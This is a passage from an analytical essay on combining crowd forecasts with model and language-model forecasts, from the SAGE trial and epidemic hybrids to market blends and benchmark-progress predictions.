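The algorithm kept the most recent 40% of the forecasts on a question and gave older ones less weight. It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. It also corrected for over- and underconfidence, which by the end of the season meant slight extremizing.

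The models came last. In the best-scoring version, a model counted as much as eight forecasters of average skill on time-series questions and as much as four on the others, where the models were less sophisticated. If n average forecasters have answered a time-series question, the model's weight is therefore

8 / (n + 8)

The model gets 50% of the weight when eight people have answered and 10% when 72 have. The team had started with a simpler rule that set the model's influence at a fixed fraction of the whole crowd's. If that fraction is a quarter, the model gets 20% of the weight however many people answer.

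The later rule makes sense if every extra forecaster brings new information. But if forecasters mostly repeat each other's errors, the hundredth adds very little, and the rule reduces the model's weight too fast as the crowd grows.

### The scores and where the gain came from

SAGE's best official method had a mean Brier score of 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.3398 for the best control method. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 0.153 and 0.170. The difference of 0.0333 is about a 10% improvement, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. Each side could submit 40 official forecasts per question, made with different methods, so both scores come from methods picked in hindsight. Among the more experimental methods, the best score was 0.3052 for SAGE and 0.3325 for the control.

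This is not a comparison between two crowds of the same size, one with models and one without. SAGE's best method used forecasts from the control group as well as its own participants, a total of 1,085 people against 538. Benjamin and colleagues reran the data afterwards, adding one part of the system at a time:

| What the forecast used | Gain over the best control method | Share of the full gain |
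|---|---|---|
| Control forecasters, combined by SAGE's algorithm | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE forecasters, combined the same way | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same forecasters plus the models | 0.033 | 100% |

So adding models at the aggregation stage accounts for only about 3% of the gain, or 0.001. The rest comes from the larger pool of forecasters and the better method of combining their forecasts.

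But the models may have contributed more than 3%. Of the 547 SAGE participants, 357 were in the two arms that showed model output. Anything those 357 learned from it is counted in the second row, mixed with the effects of doubling the crowd and showing people charts. The models would probably also have received more credit if they had been added first. They were added when the forecast already used more than a thousand people, so under the eight-forecaster rule they would have had little weight.

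Benjamin and colleagues also analyzed the questions that their strongest model covered. Combined forecasts from people who could see a model's predictions scored 6% better than combined forecasts from people who could not. Adding model forecasts at the aggregation stage improved scores by 2% to 3%. Showing people the model therefore had the larger estimated effect, but none of these effects was statistically significant on its own, so the trial is weak evidence for either method.

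### Who gained from seeing the model

To compare individual forecasters fairly, Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the scores on each question to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are still better.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
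| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The average control forecaster, who saw no charts or models, did slightly better than the average forecaster in every SAGE arm. This is weak evidence against showing people more information, because the gaps are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The control group also used another platform, and its members made more forecasts each (148 against 134). Either difference could explain such small gaps.

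The fairest test of showing forecasters a model is to compare the data arm with the data-and-model arm, because the team assigned people to them at random. Adding the model improved the mean score by 0.012 and the median by 0.042. The effect may have been larger on the 44% of questions that came with a model prediction. Scores also varied more in the data-and-model arm (a standard deviation of 1.14, against 0.99), which could mean the model helped some people and misled others.

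The results for skilled forecasters fit that explanation. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the model's predictions scored an average of −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group. Average forecasters did not benefit. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need enough expertise to know when and how to use a model's output.

Letting forecasters adjust the model did not help. They rarely changed the settings, and the group that could change them did not do well on the questions with charts. Having some control over an algorithm may make people more willing to use it, but they will not necessarily improve it.

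Knowing when to trust the model was also difficult. On 153 questions, the models did better than the average person and slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts. The scores of the best model and that human combination had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so they tended to do well on different ones. Knowing in advance which to follow would have helped a lot, but Benjamin and colleagues found no clear link between a question's features and which forecast did better. Late in the trial, they trained a classifier to predict when the model would beat the human combination. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

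Bad data, the main cause of bad model forecasts, should be easier for people to spot. Some sources, such as the OECD, changed past values when they published new ones, and some series did not suit the method at all. A forecaster who checks the source can notice these problems without knowing any statistics. METR's correction of its time horizons in March 2026 is a similar case.

### Training and thin crowds

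If people need expertise to use a model well, some of it may be teachable. The SAGE team gave randomly chosen participants about half an hour of training through a cartoon story, which covered reasoning about probabilities, how each model worked, and how to avoid trusting models too much or too little. The other participants read popular articles about forecasting. Afterwards, the trained group was 0.56 standard deviations more accurate. Participants who saw an animated version of the story did better than those who saw a static one.

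This is a large effect for half an hour's work. But the course taught general forecasting skills alongside the lessons on models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from people using the models better.

Benjamin and colleagues think the main benefit of a hybrid system is that the same number of people can cover more questions. They simulated a smaller crowd by deleting random groups of users. Accuracy fell less when the combined forecast included models, as we would expect from a rule that gives a model more weight when fewer people answer.

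A system that recommended questions to forecasters based on their skills and past choices also improved scores by up to 7%. In a simulation without models, the team periodically dropped the worst forecasters and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375 with 38% of the forecasts.

Questions about AI benchmarks often attract few forecasters, and when they do, a model could help more than the 3% from the main trial suggests.

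### How much weight people give a model

The trial showed how accurate people were after seeing a model, but not how closely they had followed it. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated this with unpaid volunteers on the SAGE platform. One group saw a chart of past values, and the other saw the same chart with an ARIMA prediction and its 95% interval. They assumed that a forecaster who sees the model's forecast m will answer

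y = αx + (1 − α)m

where x is what she would have answered without it and 1 − α is the weight she gives the model. Nobody can observe x for someone who has already seen the model, so Abeliuk and colleagues used the forecasts of the chart-only group on the same question at about the same time.

The average α was 0.86, so people gave the model a weight of only 0.14. The spread of the forecasts fits this estimate. If everyone moves 14% of the way towards the same number, the variance falls to 0.86², or 74%, of what it was. The actual variance fell to 71%, from 0.073 without the model to 0.052 with it.

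People therefore ignored the model far more than they anchored on it, though they seem to have anchored on it for some questions. One was about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June 2018. As the date approached, the chart-only group moved towards the right answer, while people who saw the model stayed closer to its forecast.

Abeliuk and colleagues ranked the volunteers on a separate set of 126 questions that had no models, and the more accurate half made better use of the model. When the model contradicted the group's existing view, the skilled half gave it a weight of about 0.15 and the other half about 0.07. The skilled half also gave the model more weight on questions where it would turn out to help more, adding 4.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of helpfulness. The other half added 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

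The skilled half of the forecasters gave the model 4.4 points more weight when it supported what they already believed, and the other half gave it 7.6 points more. A model is most useful when it disagrees with people and is right, so this habit wastes some of its value. In simulations, however, Abeliuk and colleagues found that the habit had little effect on accuracy and that most of the harm came on questions where the model performed poorly.

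Abeliuk and colleagues also found that people gave the model less weight on harder questions. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) found that people relied more on algorithms as tasks became harder. But they compared an algorithm's advice with advice from other people, whereas Abeliuk and colleagues compared the model's forecast with the forecaster's own opinion. Both findings could hold if people facing a hard question prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but prefer their own judgement to either.

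Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, also found that people preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. Experienced professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. But the skilled volunteers on SAGE relied on the model more than others did. The results may differ because Abeliuk and colleagues defined skill by past accuracy, while Logg and colleagues looked at professional experience. If so, someone who wants a crowd that uses models well should select people by their past accuracy rather than their professional experience.

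Abeliuk and colleagues describe the model and the people as about equally accurate. If they were exactly equal, the Brier formula would give each forecast half the weight, so the model's weight of 0.14 would have been too low. With a disagreement D of 0.04, the low weight would have added 0.04 × 0.36², or about 0.005, to the Brier score. A weight of 0.14 is best only if the model's score is worse than the people's by 0.72 × D, or 0.029 for the same D.

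Abeliuk and colleagues are less critical of the volunteers. In their simulations, giving the model more weight improved forecasts on questions where the model was good, but worsened them by somewhat more where it was poor. They conclude that people should mostly trust themselves unless they have strong reasons to expect the model to do better. Their method also cannot distinguish distrust of the model from confidence in one's own answer, because both give an α near 1.

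### Counting the model twice

Once people have seen a model, their forecasts are no longer independent of it. If everyone gives the model a weight of v, their average already contains the model at that weight. An analyst who then pools the average with the model, using a weight of w, gives the model a total weight of

w + (1 − w)v

With w at one half:

| Weight people already give the model | Total weight after pooling equally | Pooling weight needed for a total of one half |
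|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −1.50 |

Double counting is a minor problem when people follow the model as little as the SAGE volunteers did. In the 2019 trial, about a third of the pooled crowd was in an arm that showed model output. If those people also gave the model a weight of 0.14, it made up about 5% of the crowd's average on questions where the model made a prediction. Adding the model again with a weight of 10% would have brought its total weight to 14%.

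A crowd can also give a model too much weight even when every member uses it sensibly. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, study groups in which everyone has seen some of the same evidence. Suppose 16 people forecast METR's best 80% horizon. Each sees the same trend model's prediction of 6.4 hours and has one independent piece of private evidence. The trend is as informative as four pieces of private evidence, so each person correctly gives it 4/5 of the weight, and the average of their forecasts does too. But someone who had all the evidence would give the trend only 4 / (4 + 16), or 1/5, of the weight.

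If the private evidence points on average to 3.2 hours, one doubling below the trend, the results in log units are:

- the crowd's average: 5.6 hours
- the crowd's average pooled equally with the trend model: 6.0 hours
- the best forecast from all the evidence: 3.7 hours

Pooling moves the forecast in the wrong direction here. The crowd is worth asking because of its private evidence, which already has too little influence before the analyst adds the model again.

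Palley and Soll propose a method called *pivoting*, in which each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's. In this example the predictions would average about 6.2 hours, because each person expects the others to stay close to the trend they have all seen. The crowd's actual average is lower, at 5.6 hours, which shows that the private evidence favours a lower number. The analyst therefore moves the forecast further down, and to reach 3.7 hours she has to move it by 3.75 times the gap between 6.2 and 5.6, measured in doublings. With such a large multiplier, a few careless predictions could ruin the result.

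A simpler safeguard is to ask people for a forecast before showing them the model. The analyst can then pool these first answers with the model without counting the model twice. Asking again after they see the model shows how much weight each person gives it. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing a model at 80% has covered a quarter of the distance, so her weight on the model is 0.25. Over enough questions, comparing the two sets of answers would show whether seeing the model made people more accurate.

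This works for a new or private model, but most people who forecast time horizons have probably seen METR's chart already. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median of 3.4 hours matched the old seven-month trend, and we can't tell whether they reached that number independently or just extended the trend. If they extended it, pooling their median with a seven-month trend model would give 3.4 hours again, and one source would look like two that agreed.

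## Whether combined forecasts have beaten both components

By the Brier identity, a pool of two forecasts never scores worse than the worse of the two. If adding a crowd forecast improves on a model's forecast, that may be only because the crowd's was better. A harder test is whether the pool also beats the better forecast.

Many published results don't show whether a combined forecast beat both of its components. For example, SAGE scored about 10% better than the best control method in IARPA's competition, but most of the gain came from a larger crowd and better aggregation. Studies of elections, epidemics and language-model forecasters come closer to making that comparison.

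### Thirteen states in 2020

Sethi and colleagues compared *The Economist*'s model with PredictIt prices in 13 contested states on each of the 216 days from 1 April to 2 November 2020. The mean Brier scores were:

- model: 0.1523
- market: 0.1539
- simple average of the two: 0.1499

The average beat both components, though it was only 1.6% better than the model. It also beat both on 87 of the 216 days, including each of the last 26. On the other 129 days, one component did at least as well as the average, but it was not always the same one.

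The gain was larger on the eve of the election, when the model scored 0.1339, the market 0.1414 and the average 0.1228. We can work out both forecasts for every state from the final holdings of the hypothetical trading bot, and the results reproduce all three of these scores. Four states show the pattern best:

| State | Model's chance of a Biden win | Market's chance | Result | Model's score | Market's score | Average's score |
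|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 78% | 42% | Lost | 0.610 | 0.174 | 0.359 |
| North Carolina | 67% | 45% | Lost | 0.446 | 0.203 | 0.313 |
| Minnesota | 99% | 74% | Won | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.019 |
| New Hampshire | 98% | 72% | Won | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.023 |

The model made two large errors, while the market made small errors in many states because its forecasts were too cautious. Averaging the two forecasts roughly halved the model's excess error in Florida and added very little error in Minnesota.

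The model gave Biden a higher chance than the market did in every state except Texas, so the two mostly disagreed about how well he would do overall. He won eight of the 13 states. If he had done somewhat better, the model would have been right nearly everywhere it disagreed with the market, and if he had done somewhat worse, the market would have been. The average came first because the result fell between those outcomes, which does not show that the model and the market had different strengths.

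Changing a single state is enough to show how fragile this is. The table uses the same forecasts from the eve of the election:

| Result | Model | Market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.134 | 0.141 | **0.123** |
| Biden loses Wisconsin | 0.207 | **0.168** | 0.172 |
| Biden wins Florida | **0.091** | 0.154 | 0.107 |

In both alternative results, one component beats the average. The average would still have beaten both components if Biden had lost Georgia or Arizona, where the margins were even smaller than in Wisconsin, because the model was much less confident in those two states.

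Sethi and colleagues make the same point about their comparison of the model and the market. Each method produced more than 2,800 forecasts, but these covered just 13 events, which were not independent. The election illustrates how an average can beat both components, but it provides little more than one observation as evidence that an average usually will.

### COVID-19 cases and deaths

Epidemic forecasting comes closest to combining a mechanistic model with a crowd forecast. Many epidemic models describe how infections spread from one group of people to another, and modellers fit the unknown parameters to reported cases.

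McAndrew and colleagues ran six monthly surveys from January to June 2021, in which people forecast weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. They combined these forecasts with those from computational models in what they called a *chimeric ensemble*. This gave them six combined forecasts of cases and six of deaths to score.

They used the *weighted interval score*, a standard measure for forecasts that give a range of values. It adds the median's distance from the outcome, the widths of the forecast's intervals, and a penalty for each interval that missed the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the forecast.

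For cases, the best version of the hybrid improved on the computational ensemble's score by an average of 6,111 (p = 0.043). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the p-value matches a one-sided test on six pairs of scores, and a two-sided test would give about 0.086. McAndrew and colleagues also tried five ways of filling in missing forecasts under two rules for whom to include, which made it more likely that the best result would look good by chance. The most natural version, which gave every forecaster equal weight and dropped anyone with a missing forecast, improved the score by about 2,750 (p = 0.14).

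For deaths, the hybrid did no better than the computational models, and most versions did slightly worse. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, and the models used reported cases as an early signal. McAndrew and colleagues don't know whether the human forecasters did the same.

All of these comparisons are with the computational ensemble alone. The human ensemble was about as accurate, and its median was more often closer to the true number of cases than the computational median. A hybrid that narrowly beat the computational ensemble therefore may or may not have beaten the human one.

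There is also reason to expect little from averaging here, because the human and computational medians for cases were either both too high or both too low in all six surveys. As with probabilities of a yes/no event, their average could beat both overall only because the closer one changed from survey to survey. The people and the models seem to have had much of the same information about where the epidemic was going.

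An earlier project by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues found a similar difference between forecasts of cases and forecasts of deaths. McAndrew and colleagues report that specialists in statistics, forecasting and epidemiology predicted COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. Their combined forecast improved predictions of cases in both countries but may have added little for deaths.

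### Feeding a crowd's forecast into an epidemic model

In a later study of influenza in the 2023/24 season, McAndrew and colleagues gave the crowd's forecast to the model as extra data instead of averaging finished forecasts. This is the fourth point of joining described at the start.

Their model divides each state's population into people who can still catch influenza, those who are infected and those in hospital. From parameters such as the number of susceptible people and how fast the virus spreads, it produces a curve of weekly hospital admissions for the whole season. A control version used only reported admissions to determine which parameters were plausible.

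For the hybrid, 25 people on Metaculus forecast two features of the curve in each of ten states: the week in which admissions would peak and how high the peak would be. Every set of parameters θ implies a peak week τ and a peak height ρ, so the modellers could check it against the crowd's forecasts as well as against the admissions so far:

plausibility of θ ∝ prior(θ) × fit to weekly admissions × f₁(τ) × f₂(ρ)

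Here f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities the crowd assigned to that peak week and that peak height. Multiplying them assumes that peak week and peak height are independent. McAndrew and colleagues doubt this and expect a better treatment to improve the results.

Suppose two sets of parameters fit the first few weeks equally well, but one leads to a peak of 1,000 admissions in late December and the other to a peak of 4,000 in February. The control model gives each curve a probability of 50%. If the crowd thinks the December peak is eight times as likely as the February one, the hybrid gives the December curve a probability of about 89%.

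The formula has one factor for the fit to each week's admissions but includes the crowd's forecast only once. The crowd therefore has the most influence early in the season, when the data are still consistent with both a small epidemic and a huge one. The formula also allows an explicit weight to change over the season, but McAndrew and colleagues kept it constant.

The next table gives average scores relative to the control model. A value of −0.86 means the weighted interval score was 86% lower than the control's. Lower scores are better.

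| Forecast | Four weeks before the peak | At the peak | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height, hybrid | −0.86 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| Peak height, people only | −0.94 | −0.85 | +4.26 |
| Peak week, hybrid | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.25 |
| Peak week, people only | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.91 |

The hybrid beat the control model in all six comparisons, but it beat both components in only three, and never with both differences statistically significant. Its lead over people alone was not significant for forecasts of the peak week made four weeks before the peak (p = 0.31) or forecasts of the peak height made at the peak (p = 0.19). Four weeks after the peak, its height forecasts were significantly better than people's but not significantly better than the control's (p = 0.60). People alone forecast the peak week significantly better than the hybrid, both at the peak and afterwards.

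Adding the model brought no clear gain on the questions the crowd answered, but it was more useful for questions the crowd had not answered. People forecast only the peak, and the hybrid used their forecasts to predict weekly admissions for the rest of the season. These weekly forecasts were better than the control's at horizons of more than four weeks when the peak was at least five weeks away.

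Near the peak, the hybrid's forecasts for one to four weeks ahead were worse than the control's. The crowd's forecasts led the model to assume fewer susceptible people, which stopped it from predicting enormous epidemics but also made it miss part of the rapid growth just before the peak. McAndrew and colleagues suggest giving the admissions data more weight in forecasts up to four weeks ahead and the human forecasts more weight beyond that.

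They also extended the crowd's forecasts to the other 40 states. For each one, they found the mixture of the ten original states that best matched its past admissions, then mixed the crowd's forecasts in the same proportions. The extended forecasts were about as good as the originals for the peak week but significantly worse for the peak height.

A trend model could use traders' forecast of a doubling time in much the same way, which would save human effort even if it didn't improve on that forecast. But the influenza results cover only one season, which all 50 states shared, so they provide far less evidence than 50 independent tests would.

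### Language models blended with market prices

The largest tests combine market prices with probabilities that language models generate from the news. These language models are not scaling models, and they can use almost any public information, much of which traders have also read. The tests are still useful because they include enough questions to show when a second forecast adds information to a market price.

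*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a weighted blend of a language model's forecast and a crowd's can beat both. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) trace the idea to that paper and use its weight of 0.2 on the model for one of their own blends.

A year later, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger system built at Bridgewater's AIA Labs. The system searches and forecasts ten times independently, has a supervising language model look into the disagreements, and moves the resulting probability closer to 0 or 1. Alur and colleagues estimated the blending weight by regression. To check it, they left out each forecast in turn, fitted the weight to the others, and scored the blend on the omitted forecast.

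| Question set | Language model | Market | Weight on the model | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketLiquid, 1,610 forecasts | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| FB-Market, 76 questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

On MarketLiquid, the blend beat the better component by about 4%. The questions came from actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The 95% interval for the language model's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the best weight was very probably above zero. The interval may be too narrow if the resampling treated all 1,610 forecasts as independent, since they cover only 322 markets, with five dates each.

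On FB-Market, the blend lost to the language model. This looks like a failure for combining forecasts, but the language model's score of 0.075 matches that of a version that had already seen the market price. Alur and colleagues report how search and prices affected the scores on the same questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model with price only | 0.103 |
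| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model with search only | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and price | 0.075 |

The version with search and the market price was already a combined forecast, and it beat both the search-only version and the price alone. Pooling it with the price counted the price twice.

Without search, seeing the market price improved the language model's score from 0.116 to 0.103, but the model would have done better by repeating the price. It apparently moved away from the price without good reason, whereas with search it had information to add.

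### ForecastGym

The newest test gives the opposite result. Tao and colleagues collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, leaving out markets priced below 10% or above 90%. Every two days, they recorded what four search services returned for each question. After the questions resolved, they showed the saved results to four language models in date order, without the market prices.

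The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each gave a new forecast at every collection date. For the 144 questions that had settled, the scores were:

| Forecast | Last date | All dates |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Blend, models weighted 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| Blend, models weighted 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.200 |

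Both blends beat the language models, as expected since they relied mostly on the more accurate market forecasts, but neither beat the market. Even a weight of 0.2 on the models made the blend slightly less accurate than the market alone.

Tao and colleagues also showed Gemini the market price and its own trading position before it made a forecast. The gap between its forecasts and the market price shrank by about half. Gemini's Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so it did no better than a formula at weighting its own forecast against the price.

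### Why one average helped and the other did not

The formula for the best weight explains why the election and ForecastGym results differ. The best weight depends only on the two components' scores and their disagreement, D. We can calculate D from the score of an equal-weight average, which is D/4 better than the mean of the components' scores.

In the election, the mean of 0.1523 and 0.1539 is 0.1531, and the average scored 0.1499. So

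D = 4 × (0.1531 − 0.1499) = 0.0128

best weight on the model = ½(1 + 0.0016 / 0.0128) = 0.56

Equal weights were therefore almost ideal. The gap between the components' scores, 0.0016, was well below D/2, or 0.0064, so the average beat both.

For the last date in ForecastGym, the mean of 0.219 and 0.176 is 0.1975, and the equal blend scored 0.189:

D = 4 × (0.1975 − 0.189) = 0.034

best weight on the models = ½(1 − 0.043 / 0.034) = −0.13

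The gap between the scores was larger than D, so no positive weight on the language models could have helped. The published scores are rounded to three decimals, so D could be anywhere from 0.030 to 0.038, but even the top of that range is below the gap. The same D gives a score of 0.179 for the blend with a weight of 0.2, which matches the published score.

The same calculation for the other results gives:

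| Test | Model's score minus market's | D | Best weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, all 216 days | −0.002 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| Election, last day | −0.008 | 0.059 | 0.56 |
| AIA Forecaster on MarketLiquid | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| ForecastGym, last date | 0.043 | 0.034 | Below 0 |
| ForecastGym, all dates | 0.025 | 0.026 | About 0 |

For MarketLiquid, D is calculated from the fitted weight of 0.33, rather than the reverse. An equal average would have scored about 0.107 there, nearly as good as the fitted blend and better than the market's 0.111.

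The components typically disagreed by 11 points in the election as a whole and by 16 to 24 points in the other cases. The cases differed in how much of this disagreement was useful. Over all dates in ForecastGym, the models' excess score was almost exactly equal to D, as it would be if the market already reflected all of the models' information.

Tao and colleagues also simulated betting on each model's forecast whenever it differed from the market price by more than 5 points, then selling at the next date. These bets lost money for all four models because prices tended to move further from the models' forecasts. The models were as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

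Most of the models' large errors came from missing information rather than bad reasoning. In one case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000 sales, and the album sold 61,000. Someone in the market evidently had better sales data. On a question like this, a blend can only move the market's forecast towards the models' less informed forecasts.

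The gap also varied by subject, which a single weight for all questions doesn't reflect. On ordinary sports contracts, which made up more than half of the forecasts, the models' Brier score was within 0.004 of the market's. An equally weighted average would have beaten both there if D was more than 0.008, which seems likely because D was 0.026 overall. Nearly all of the gap came from other subjects, including questions about culture, such as album sales and awards.

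Newer language models may do better. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208 on the last date. With D unchanged at 0.034, it would get a weight of about 0.03 in the blend. An equal blend would beat the market only if the language model scored below 0.193.

### Answers hidden in search results

The results for AIA Forecaster and ForecastGym may also differ because of how the researchers handled past events. Alur and colleagues tested AIA Forecaster on MarketLiquid using events that had already happened. A language model that searches the web after an event can find the answer by accident, even if its search is limited to older pages. For example, a match preview may keep its original date after the publisher has replaced the text with the final score.

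Tao and colleagues measured this leakage on 60 questions by repeating their searches after the questions had settled, using each service's own filter to exclude later pages. The results from one service nearly revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions, and those from another for 60%. Gemini scored 0.080 and 0.137 with these filtered results, compared with 0.224 with the results one of the services had returned at the time. A leak of this size could make a model that trails the market appear to beat it easily.

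Leaks would also make a blend look better than it is. They give the language model correct information that traders did not have, and this gives the model a positive weight in the blend.

Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for leaks in search results and estimated that about 1.65% of the results contained one. Removing every flagged result from another question set hardly changed the score. But when they checked 502 searches by hand, they found that the model had caught only 16 of 25 leaks.

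The same doubt applies to TimeSeek, which also relied on date-filtered search. Lee and colleagues compared ten language models with Kalshi prices. They averaged the forecasts of pairs of models but did not combine any model's forecasts with the market's. The best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi-k2.5, had a Brier score 4.1% worse than the market's, compared with 6.8% worse for Claude alone.

Their figures still allow a rough check of whether blending Claude's forecasts with the market price would have helped. Claude differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of 750 forecasts, so D, the mean squared difference between the two, was at least 303/750 × 0.2², or 0.016. Giving Claude some weight would have improved on the market's Brier score if 6.8% of that score was less than D. This condition was met unless the market scored worse than about 0.24, which is nearly as bad as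 always answering 50%. A third of the prices were above 90% or below 10%, so the market almost certainly scored much better than that.

The results for these large disagreements also support giving a model more weight when the price is near 50%. Lee and colleagues report that Claude did better than the market in 81% of the 68 forecasts where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of the 81 forecasts where it was above 90% or below 10%. Several of these forecasts can come from the same market.

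Forecasting questions that are still open avoids the leak altogether. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system every night on live markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. They did not report a score for a blend of the two, but the mean squared difference between the system and the price, D, was 0.052 on 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open.

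If D was similar on the markets that closed, an equal average would have scored about 0.093, better than either the system or the market. This suggests that leaks don't explain all of the gain on MarketLiquid, and that a system that can follow up its own searches may find information that ForecastGym's fixed search results leave out. But 64 markets are too few to show that the system was better than the market, let alone that a blend would have beaten both.

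## Crowds against trend models on AI progress

Combining a crowd forecast with a trend model's forecast improves accuracy most when one is too high and the other is too low. To check whether this happens with AI progress, we need crowd and trend forecasts of the same quantity for about the same date, both published before the outcome. Few such pairs exist, and in most of them the two forecasts were both too high or both too low.

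### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict how language models would do a year later on two hard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school competitions. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters were far too low on both:

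| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters predicted about half of the gain on MMLU and about a seventh of the gain on MATH. They had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than theirs.

There was no dated trend forecast to compare with the crowd's. The researchers who built MATH came closest when they wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that larger models alone would not be enough. Their remark is not specific enough to score, but a curve fitted to model size would probably have been too low as well.

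Steinhardt's forecasts were much better after he saw these results. In mid-2022 he published probability distributions for benchmark scores in July 2023, and the actual scores fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU.

In the larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts over four months, with rounds of discussion in between (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question concerned gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. The institute picked out this result because it was so surprising, so it is a poor guide to the tournament's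 average accuracy. Again, there was no trend forecast for comparison.

Forecasts on ordinary benchmarks were a little better, but still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a reading test. Steinhardt, however, thought the machine-learning researchers in the tournament had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU.

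Discussion may also have made the groups' errors more alike. Both ended up expecting the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. A commenter found in the tournament's report that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their estimates after talking to them, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by less. The commenter thought even the experts' first estimates were too low.

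### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the best record of a crowd forecasting AI benchmarks a year ahead. It had 421 respondents, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Almost any other crowd would expect slower progress.

The table shows the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the result. Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained it. OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores while people were still answering.

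| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

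On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that each system starts from and 1 is the level of human experts.

These are good forecasts for a year in which most scores rose a great deal. The average of the last column is 81%, so the intervals were about as wide as they should have been. However, that average covers only five outcomes, and fewer than 40% of each question's respondents gave a usable interval. The few dozen respondents who explained their answers sometimes reasoned badly. For example, some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the theoretical maximum.

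The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was also partly due to luck. Forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the final score, and those made after it had a median about 10% above, so their errors partly cancelled. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final score came from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower numbers. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 19%.

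Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

### A trend model's forecasts for the same benchmarks

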